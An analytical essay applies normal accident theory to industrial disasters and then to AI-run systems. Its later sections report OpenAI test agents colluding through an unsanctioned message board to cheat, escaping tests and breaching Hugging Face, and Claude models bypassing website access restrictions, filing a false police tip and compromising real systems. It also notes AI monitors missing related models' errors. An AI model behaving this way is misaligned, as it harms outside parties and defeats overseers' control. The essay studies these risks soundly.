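The problem grows as engineers aim for greater reliability. As Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* (2024), a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours has to survive whatever might happen in that time. To make it ten times more reliable, engineers must also deal with conditions ten times rarer. Regulators expect an airliner's critical parts to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no set of tests could cover everything that might happen in that time.

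Downer answers that the aviation industry learned from its crashes, and that the lessons stayed useful because new designs closely resembled old ones. Not every aircraft failure counts as a rational accident. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, apparently because somebody had left out bolts, Downer called it an avoidable error.

Discovering facts this way requires accidents, and aviation has had hundreds of instructive ones. Few people would accept hundreds of reactor meltdowns for the same purpose, let alone an accidental nuclear war. Downer therefore argues that the safety of jetliners is not a good reason to trust similar calculations for nuclear plants.

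### Bounded rationality

Sagan seems to concede part of the objection by adding bounded rationality to normal accident theory. The economist Herbert Simon used that term to mean that people have to simplify because their time, attention and information are limited, so bounded rationality is a kind of ignorance.

Bounded rationality mostly concerns facts that no one has connected. American power companies sent the NRC 2,000 reports a year, or about eight per working day, which a small office could read. But comparing each of a year's reports with every other would take nearly two million comparisons, and collecting more information would make the task harder.

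Limited attention is also a poor candidate for a root cause, because nobody can remove it. Gravity causes every fall from a ladder, but an inspector who wants to prevent more falls will look at the ladder. Similarly, all organizations have limited attention, but some systems demand much more of it than others. More staff or better computers would let an organization notice more, though only up to a point.

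Organizations can also marginalize unlikely events by "transforming them into assumptions of impossibility", as Sagan writes in a passage quoted in *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013). People who assume an event is impossible are worse off than people who know they are ignorant, because they see no reason to prepare for it.

### Lifeboats and seat belts

Dulac and colleagues' example of lifeboats weakens Perrow's claim that catastrophe is inevitable in some systems. It also weakens the objection that the cause is ignorance, because people can be safe without the missing knowledge.

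The *Titanic* illustrates both points. A vice president of the company that owned it said afterwards that he had thought the ship unsinkable, based on the best expert advice. He was ignorant of a real danger, but the ship had lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard, and the company could have provided the rest without knowing anything more about icebergs.

Flight 243 shows how this approach can fail. The straps in its skin were also a general safeguard, meant to contain a tear whatever caused it, but they depended on a false belief about how long a crack could get. The seat belts worked because their designers had to know only that passengers might need something to hold them in their seats, and didn't have to know anything about metal fatigue.

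General safeguards also need time to work. Passengers can board lifeboats only if the ship sinks slowly enough, and a commander can check a false missile warning only if the system allows a delay. Where coupling is very tight, engineers may have to loosen it before such a safeguard can help. They can make this structural change without knowing what will go wrong.

### What ignorance explains and what forecasters can do

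Accidents caused by undiscovered facts are cases of ignorance, however complicated the system. Downer's epistemic accidents are of this kind, though often no reasonable effort would have uncovered the fact in time. Few of Perrow's normal accidents are, because they usually involve familiar failures.

Unshared facts account for only part of what the structural explanation covers. The operators at Three Mile Island were ignorant, but the warning they needed already existed. The root cause is an incentive if people withhold such a warning out of self-interest, but it is structural if they mean well and the organization gives them no reliable way to pass the warning on. The two workers in the team theory example, who needed a telephone, had this structural problem. But a telephone is cheap, so accidents of this sort are not inevitable in the way Perrow claims.

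The case for treating structure as a separate cause is strongest where the facts are unconnected, there are too many combinations to search, and engineers could safely separate the parts. A critic can still call this ignorance, but it is ignorance that complexity produces. Advice to learn more would not help the engineers choose among 166 million combinations of three, but they could act on advice to divide the plant into sections.

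When a fact is undiscovered, forecasters cannot name it, but they can identify where surprises are likely, such as in a new material or an aircraft kept in service beyond the conditions its tests covered, and recommend introducing changes slowly. When facts are known but unshared, another forecast adds little unless it reaches the people who need it. Fukushima may have moved from the first category to the second. According to Downer, its flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when engineers designed the plant, but arguably not the best available by 2011, when the tsunami overwhelmed them.

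When nobody has connected the relevant facts, forecasters are unlikely to predict the exact path of an accident. They can do more good by identifying which designs are prone to accidents, as Perrow tried to do, so that regulators know what to simplify. An exact-looking probability can do harm. In 1975 an official American study, WASH-1400, calculated the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of individual parts. Three years later, a review group sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that such studies did not emphasize their uncertainties enough. Downer argues that confidence in such calculations left governments and plants unprepared for a meltdown. At Fukushima the emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater, and operators had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges.

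## The objection that the cause is incentives

In 2008, three years before the tsunami, engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima, calculated that a wave there could reach 15.7 metres, but TEPCO built no new defences. Cases like this suggest another objection to the structural explanation, which is that the people in charge of dangerous systems often know about the danger and ignore it because acting would take money or time, or damage their standing. On this view, complexity is mainly an excuse, since nobody can blame a manager for an interaction that nobody could have foreseen.

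A critic who blames incentives would expect redesign to help little, because people who profit from running a complex plant too hard would also run a simpler one too hard.

### Perrow's verdict on famous disasters

Perrow's own writing strongly supports this objection. In the encyclopedia article, Perrow says that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska were not true system accidents. Designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in each case, and all four were "clearly avoidable". Perrow later said the same of Fukushima and of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In Perrow's view, bad management caused these disasters, though complexity and coupling made them more likely.

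Perrow had been less clear about Fukushima at first. *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* (Perrow 2011) stresses weak regulators and companies' incentives not to play safe, but its abstract presents the disaster as the kind of cascade that normal accidents produce. The difference suggests that the same facts can support either label until somebody examines what the managers knew.

### The 2008 financial crisis

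Some scholars explained the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident, because banks had become tightly linked and their products hard to understand. Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, rejected this use of the theory, arguing that the people who ran the big financial firms knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and the public to great risks. He also denied that prevailing beliefs about markets had misled them, because in his view they had shaped those beliefs to serve themselves.

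Many warnings had come from the firms' own risk assessors, government agencies, the investor Warren Buffett and thousands of articles. According to Perrow, Goldman Sachs bet against the loans it was selling to clients. That is good evidence about Goldman Sachs, but weaker evidence about firms that kept such loans and lost money on them. Perrow himself calls the evidence in the 2010 study anecdotal.

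According to that study, complexity and coupling "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive", but this understates their importance. If firms had been less tightly linked, the same deception might have ruined some lenders and their clients without disrupting the world economy. Until 1999, American law kept commercial and investment banking in separate firms, which Perrow describes as a degree of modularity. If that separation would have contained the losses, structure was also a root cause of the catastrophe, even though incentives explain why the losses began.

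### Fukushima

TEPCO had several chances to prepare for a large tsunami. The main ones appear in TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013):

| Year | What TEPCO learned | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A flood cut the power at a French nuclear plant, Le Blayais | Studied the cause but not the consequences |
| 2002 | A government body said that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench offshore | Left the question to a society of civil engineers |
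| 2004 | A tsunami flooded pumps at a nuclear plant in India | Took no immediate measures |
| 2006 | A trainee worked out what higher waves would do and how to prepare for them | Did not seriously consider the proposals |
| 2008 | Its own calculation gave a wave of 15.7 metres | Estimated the cost of a barrier, then asked the society to review the method |

In August 2010 an employee worried about the delay got TEPCO to set up a working group on tsunami defences. The group was still working on 11 March 2011, when a wave of up to 15 metres struck a plant prepared for one of 5.7 metres. The water flooded the emergency generators, and the reactors overheated.

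TEPCO (2012) admitted that it could have acted on the earlier tsunami studies. It had feared that publishing them would force it to shut the plant immediately, and that better protection against severe accidents would help its opponents in court and encourage the anti-nuclear movement. CBS News' *Japan utility* reported the admission as the company's first acknowledgement that it could have avoided the crisis.

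Perrow says TEPCO admitted it had been warned and chose to ignore the danger. In TEPCO's own, milder account, the specialists who estimated wave heights did not realize that a wave above ground level at the site would lead directly to a severe accident, and departments did not share what they knew. A company has reason to prefer this explanation, since poor communication sounds better than greed. But TEPCO also admitted that it feared a shutdown and lawsuits, which makes its account more believable.

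If TEPCO had lost nothing by acting, the disaster probably would not have happened in the same form. TEPCO thinks that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing backup power might have prevented the worst. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that protective measures would have taken about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). TEPCO had 32 months between finishing its calculations in July 2008 and the tsunami.

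It is harder to say what TEPCO's managers knew. The district court ordered former executives to pay 13 trillion yen because it considered the government's earthquake assessment credible and a huge tsunami foreseeable. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the Tokyo High Court reversed this decision and found the tsunami was not foreseeable. The High Court did not consider the experts' predictions "pressing data" that required immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

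Courts also disagree about whether anybody could have prevented the accident. In September 2026, an Osaka court rejected a claim against the government, finding a substantial possibility that the accident could have happened anyway, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

TEPCO estimated that a barrier would cost several tens of billions of yen. At 50 billion yen, a barrier that worked would have been worth building for anyone who expected to pay for the 13 trillion yen of damage and thought there was more than about a 0.4 percent chance of needing the barrier. TEPCO's managers may have thought the chance was lower, which would be ignorance, or they may not have expected to pay, which would be an incentive to wait.

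Organizational failure and incentives are hard to separate because incentives can keep people ignorant. TEPCO says it was reluctant to learn from the French flood because new measures would have cost money and added work, and because it might have lost the plant's permit if it admitted the danger. A company with nothing to lose would have asked whether a flood could cut the power at Fukushima too, and the trainee's work in 2006 shows it could have found out with reasonable effort.

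There is a strong case that incentives caused the Fukushima disaster. The plant's structure contributed, since one flood could disable nearly all its sources of power, but this common-mode failure was foreseeable. A parliamentary commission called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion among TEPCO, the regulators and the government. Although the commission described the root causes as organizational and regulatory systems, collusion is mainly a matter of incentives.

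### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. On each flight, new software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although each aircraft had two. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

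*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, says that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the system worked differently in the airliner, and pilots did not learn about important differences.

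Ignorance partly explains the first crash, because the pilots lacked information that Boeing had. It explains less of the second, because by then pilots had received instructions on what to do if the software malfunctioned. Without a deadline and sales to protect, Boeing would probably have made the software compare readings from the two sensors before either crash, as it did in the later redesign.

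In Perrow's terms, the Boeing crashes look like component failure accidents, because one part failed and the consequences followed a foreseeable path. Delegated certification, which let Boeing employees help certify their own company's aircraft, is a feature of the organization, but it was dangerous mostly because Boeing wanted the aircraft approved quickly. Delegation removed a check on Boeing's incentives, so an independent inspector might have prevented the crashes even if those incentives had stayed the same.

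### Did the people in charge know?

Kroll and colleagues generalize from such cases, calling it "a common misconception" that disasters like Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They argue that the hazards were well known but social, political and economic factors kept organizations from acting.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 fits this description. The bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds, and the bank then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. The people who needed the warning had received it, but the bank's pursuit of growth gave them a reason to explain it away.

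At Three Mile Island, by contrast, engineers elsewhere in the industry knew about the danger, but the operators did not. A hazard can be well known within an organization without the person at the controls knowing about it. Knowledge of a hazard supports an incentive explanation only if the people who had it could have acted on it.

Kroll and colleagues partly accept this objection, but they also write that people who run a system should generally be assumed to act in good faith, and that designers would usually remove a dangerous behaviour if they foresaw it. They apply both views to Chernobyl. Soviet leaders had rushed the construction of reactors, and operators delayed a safety test late into the night so that factories could meet their quarterly quotas. But the operators insisted they had followed procedure, and investigators found no single failed component. Kroll and colleagues attribute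 the explosion partly to apparently minor changes to the control rods, which engineers had not recorded properly.

Hindsight also makes dangers look better known than they were. After Bhopal, American safety inspectors examined a similar Union Carbide plant in West Virginia and approved it. Nine months later a gas leak there sent about 135 people to hospital. The inspectors returned and found "an accident waiting to happen". Perrow uses the case to show how much an accident changes what investigators see, but he later used the same phrase about Fukushima. TEPCO's 2008 calculation is much better evidence that the danger was known than a description written afterward, because it was made before the tsunami.

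Incentives to cut corners are also common, and few companies that have them ever cause a disaster like Bhopal. A critic who finds production pressure after a disaster therefore has to show that removing it would have made a difference, just as a defender of the structural explanation has to show the same for complexity.

### The word "accident"

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to dividing the risks of human extinction from AI into accidents and misuse, because he thinks these terms make recklessness harder to see. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the disaster, and "misuse" suggests that somebody wanted it. Krueger expects something in between, because he thinks most people are somewhat selfish and developers will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

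Several readers replied that "accident" just means an unintended loss. The official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name but still blamed many people, and the public blames Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. One reader thought that Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was worse because it suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger answered that people who say "accident" often then reason as if nobody could have foreseen the outcome.

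The readers are right about the dictionary meaning, but Krueger has a point about how people argue. The term "normal accident" carries the same danger. Perrow thought owners would avoid it, but an owner who has already decided to keep the plant running may welcome an explanation in which no manager is at fault. What Krueger calls structural risk is mostly a matter of incentives, so the complaint supports the incentive explanation even though it uses the rival explanation's term.

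### Where incentives enter

Incentives can affect a dangerous system at three points, and they have different implications for the structural explanation.

Incentives can influence the decision to build a risky system. Perrow suspects that elites keep creating such systems partly because large catastrophes are rare, and that they often leave the public to bear the losses. He describes a reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading the currencies in which clients paid their premiums than by insuring carefully. It hired more traders, cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up risky properties. More fires and explosions followed, but the trading profits more than covered the claims. If an owner rejects an available safer design to save money, the root cause is an incentive, even if the resulting system is complex.

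Another incentive is the pressure to keep production going once the system exists. Perrow blames a rise in petrochemical accidents on companies that gave the riskiest maintenance work to poorly trained, poorly paid contractors. This pressure makes small failures more common, but the system's structure affects whether those failures can combine, so neither cause replaces the other.

The third is the interests of groups inside the organization. According to Perrow, Sagan found that such interests made training in the US nuclear forces ineffective, often prevented people from learning from accidents, and sometimes led them to draw harmful lessons. Production pressure and "macho" values also took priority over safety.

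The interests of groups within an organization differ from TEPCO's wish to avoid costs, because the organization as a whole gains nothing from them. No American government wanted an accidental nuclear war, but an officer who hides a mistake protects a career or a unit and puts everybody at risk. The incentive and structural explanations are hardest to separate in such cases, because dividing a large organization into units gives people these interests. A general who wants honest reports can stop punishing people who admit mistakes, but cannot make every unit care only about the safety of the whole.

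### Accidents without anything to gain

Perrow's main reply is that the purest system accident happens without production pressure, to people who have done nothing seriously wrong. This definition clarifies the theory but is not evidence that such accidents occur. Three Mile Island is a poor example because of the management failures that Hopkins describes. The false missile warning at Moorestown comes closer, because its operators had nothing to gain from a test tape that looked like an attack, but it was only a near miss.

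Another reply is that some of the people involved were in danger themselves, so they can't have expected to profit from disaster. The bomber crew at Thule had a strong reason to avoid a fire in their cabin, and officers who mistook a false alarm for an attack could have died in the resulting war. This is good evidence against the simple view that people knowingly trade safety for money, which Vaughan also rejects in the case of Challenger's managers.

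But people who would die in an accident may still take a risk that they consider small, as drivers do when they speed. If they take it because they do not know how large it is, the cause may be ignorance instead of structure. The people in danger also often do not make the decision, and then their wish to survive cannot correct it. According to Kroll and colleagues, the US Navy shortened an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion under Cold War pressure and left out safety-critical work so that it could return to service sooner. The Navy made this decision on shore, and the Scorpion was later lost with its whole crew.

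### What better incentives would leave

Better incentives would reduce the risk, probably by a lot. Take the imaginary plant with 1,000 parts, where any three failures have a one in a billion chance of causing an accident in a given year. Suppose that production pressure had doubled the chance of each failure. Without it, any three independent failures would be only an eighth as likely to coincide. The yearly risk of an accident would be:

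| | With production pressure | Without production pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One connected plant | 15% | 2% |
| Ten separate sections | 0.16% | 0.02% |

With these numbers, either removing the pressure or dividing the plant prevents most accidents, so it makes little sense to ask whether the pressure or the plant's connections are the real cause. But a connected plant with perfect incentives would still have an accident about once in 50 years, which may be too often if the accident could be catastrophic.

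Real incentives are also hard to remove. Perrow thinks Europe's mostly state-run nuclear plants are safer than private ones, but Chernobyl was state-run and had quotas to meet. The flood walls at Le Blayais, another state-run plant, allowed for the highest tide but not for the force of the waves, a mistake people can make without a profit motive. In the United States, the nuclear regulator made fewer inspections after a senator who had received large donations from the industry threatened to halve its budget unless it did so.

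The law has had mixed success. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that a judge disagreed with the US government's request to drop the criminal case against Boeing over the 737 MAX but had to grant it. Civil courts can still make the crashes expensive. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million to the family of one of the 157 people who died in the second crash. The cost of Fukushima should have been an even stronger warning to Japanese nuclear companies, yet two top executives of one resigned in September 2026 in a scandal over tampering with earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

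Companies can sometimes restrain themselves. Large internet firms set an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail, and delay new features when the service exceeds it. Kroll and colleagues report that leaders can often override the limit, but that firms deliberately discourage this. They think the limit works mainly because engineers got leaders to commit in advance to a long-term reputation for reliability, despite short-term pressure to release products. They write that pressure has to come from outside when safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones. Even then, they expect such measures to reduce risk but never eliminate it.

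Nuclear forces show how much danger can remain when leaders have the right incentives. No president or general would have benefited from an accidental war in 1962, and no fine could have given them a better reason to avoid one. They could have reduced the pressure on subordinates to hide mistakes, but as long as they wanted to be able to retaliate within minutes, they had very little time to recognize a false warning.

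## How AI-run systems could make such accidents more likely

In an AI-run system, AI models, alone or in teams, make operating decisions that people used to make. People build such systems partly for speed, which leaves less slack. AI models are also hard to understand and tend to make the same mistakes, and teams of them can be badly organized, much as teams of people can. Each of these factors could bring a system closer to the kind Perrow considered most dangerous, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

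### Speed and the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

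At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The pause added slack whatever the cause, so it could work without anyone knowing what had gone wrong.

Other pauses did harm. Many firms had set their own systems to stop trading if prices moved too far. Stopping protected each firm, but so many buyers left the market at once that some shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

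The feedback loop and the conflicting safeguards fit Perrow's theory well, but incentives also played a part. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later admitted to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much this contributed to the crash.

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules and were much faster than today's language models, which may take seconds or minutes over each step, so the crash is evidence about automation in general. But coupling depends on how quickly a system acts compared with the people who could stop it, and a company may take weeks to notice what its AI models have done.

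### Opacity

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for ‘Normal AI Accidents’* (2018). He argued that people cannot easily follow how an AI system reaches its decisions, so they will struggle to foresee how it will interact with everything connected to it. If the system also acts quickly, they may not be able to correct it in time.

Language models have strengthened this argument. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until it performs well, without anyone writing down the rules it follows. Engineers cannot reliably predict from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Two of the features Perrow lists for complex systems, indirect information and limited understanding, therefore apply to the model as well as to the system around it.

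*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes how this could go wrong in computer operations. Some engineers want AI agents (models that carry out tasks in steps using software tools) to respond first when an online service breaks down, and to call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but also expects that one day the agents will try to repair something they don't understand and make it worse. People will then arrive late to a problem that includes the agents' own actions, and may have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs.

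A simpler agent would be easier to understand, but could handle fewer problems. Hochstein cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller must be more complex to handle more states of a system. The complexity that makes an agent useful would therefore also make its failures baffling. This is a forecast, and Hochstein does not describe an outage that has unfolded this way.

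One case of hidden interaction between agents is well documented. In 2026 two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated tests that the AI company OpenAI had been running on its own models. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had collaborated through a message board, which OpenAI had not sanctioned, to try to cheat on their task. This is close to Perrow's definition of interactive complexity, because parts that engineers had meant to keep separate were affecting one another through a channel outside the design.

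### Models that make the same mistakes

Using several models from different companies provides redundancy only to the extent that the models fail independently, just as several alarms provide less protection if they share a power supply.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

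The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them. Part of the pattern may be due to the test questions, because accurate models miss mainly the hardest ones, and some of those have one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the official answer key.

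More recent measurements support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. The comparison with the best model slightly understates the value of voting, because a user may not know in advance which model is best.

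*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors that three models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) made in forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the questions may have differed in difficulty.

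A standard formula shows what such a correlation costs. If *n* forecasters have errors of similar size and every pair has correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters would. This table gives the result for people, with a correlation of 0.2, and for models, with 0.77:

| Forecasters consulted | Independent equivalents, people | Independent equivalents, models |
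|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Any number | at most 5 | at most 1.3 |

By this measure three people are worth more than any number of models.

Shared errors matter most for safety when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers in place of an answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. An AI monitoring AI agents could miss some of their mistakes in the same way.

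Shared models can also spread one mistake across a whole society. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model picked at random from those available, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 careful human recruiters would also have agreed about many of them, so not all of the difference is error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is likely to be rejected by the others too.

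Firms could each test such a model, find it accurate and adopt it in good faith, and still create a common-mode failure together. No firm could see the danger without knowing what the others had chosen, which makes this one of the better candidates for a structural cause.

### Teams of agents

Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular systems in which several agents divide up a task, such as writing a program. They read records of the agents' work and identified 14 kinds of failure. In one breakdown, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) attributes about 42 percent of the failures to the system's specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop, and about 37 percent to agents that withheld information or worked from conflicting assumptions. It attributes the rest to poor checking or stopping too early.

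Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). They cite Perrow's *Normal Accidents* for this claim.

A list of failures cannot establish that claim by itself, since a more capable agent might have avoided a failure by asking about an unclear role. Experiments that keep the model fixed and change only how the agents are organized are better evidence. Sah and Stiglitz made the same kind of comparison in theory, between hierarchies and polyarchies.

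Cemri and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the parts of a software company. With the same model throughout, the original system completed 25 percent of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised this to about 34 percent, and letting work go back to earlier agents until a designated reviewer approved it raised it to about 41 percent. In another system, the gains varied by model: a new arrangement improved scores on mathematics problems by less than one percentage point with one model and by more than four with another.

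Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came closer to isolating the effect of structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, using standardized tools and computing budgets. When agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, errors were 17.2 times as common as with one agent. A central coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times.

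The best arrangement depended on the task. Central coordination improved results by about 81 percent on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Perrow counts a fixed order of steps as one of the marks of tight coupling, so his theory would roughly predict this pattern.

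These experiments are the clearest evidence in the debate that structure can cause failures on its own, because the agents in each comparison had the same abilities and none gained anything from a failure. But the failures were wrong answers and unfinished programs, so they do not show that a badly organized team would cause a disaster. In many cases, the designers could also have easily fixed the problem by using a single agent instead of a team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team at much lower cost.

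That paper also describes a finding that when teams of agents debate until they agree, pressure to conform can silence a minority that has the right answer. Something similar happened on the Challenger conference call, although the Thiokol engineers fell silent partly because their managers had overruled them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes more generally that teams of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams but may do so more frequently.

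It can be hard to say which weakness caused a given failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact. Engineers cannot yet reliably predict from a team's design which failures it will have.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports that the company's Claude models worked around access restrictions on real websites and submitted a sensitive form when they should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

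In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and submitted a form saying it might know something about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

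Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the second week of October. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, quotes the police department calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip was hardly a normal accident, because it did not require a chain of small failures. Anyone who lets a model perform tasks on random live webpages can expect it to fill in a form sooner or later. Anthropic's delay of more than two months is more worrying, because if Claude had been doing something that got worse with time, the harm would have grown throughout that period. The safeguard that worked belonged to the police and was independent of Claude, so it did not share Claude's mistakes.

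In more serious cases that had come to light during the summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

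Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three such incidents, or roughly one in 47,000. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 21. A company that runs agents at large scale can therefore have rare failures quite often, even if the agents are nearly always harmless.

The search had also missed some records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A model that reviews the work of related models may overlook their errors, for the reasons Kim and colleagues give. The scan did find all four known incidents again, and no others as severe.

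All four happened in tests that the same partner built, with the same mistaken connection. The cause looks structural, because two organizations each had part of the information and nobody put the parts together. But it was simple, and somebody could have checked the connection before the tests began, just as somebody could have sent the F-15 pilots the helicopters' schedule.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

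In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of the agents that had used the unsanctioned message board took part, according to Jackson and Ford.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment that month and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

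The unplanned communication among agents fits Perrow's theory, but the company's response fits it much less well. The operators at Three Mile Island did not have the warning that engineers elsewhere had written, whereas a team inside OpenAI had seen the behaviour weeks earlier. The system's speed did not prevent anyone from stopping the test. It is unclear whether the people who saw the signs had the authority to stop it, or understood what the signs meant. The failure resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA if they did not understand the signs, but production pressure is a likelier explanation if they did.

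### The school in Minab

The most serious event of 2026 in which AI may have played a part was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. It is also the event about which least is certain. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials blame the deaths at the school on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

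Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

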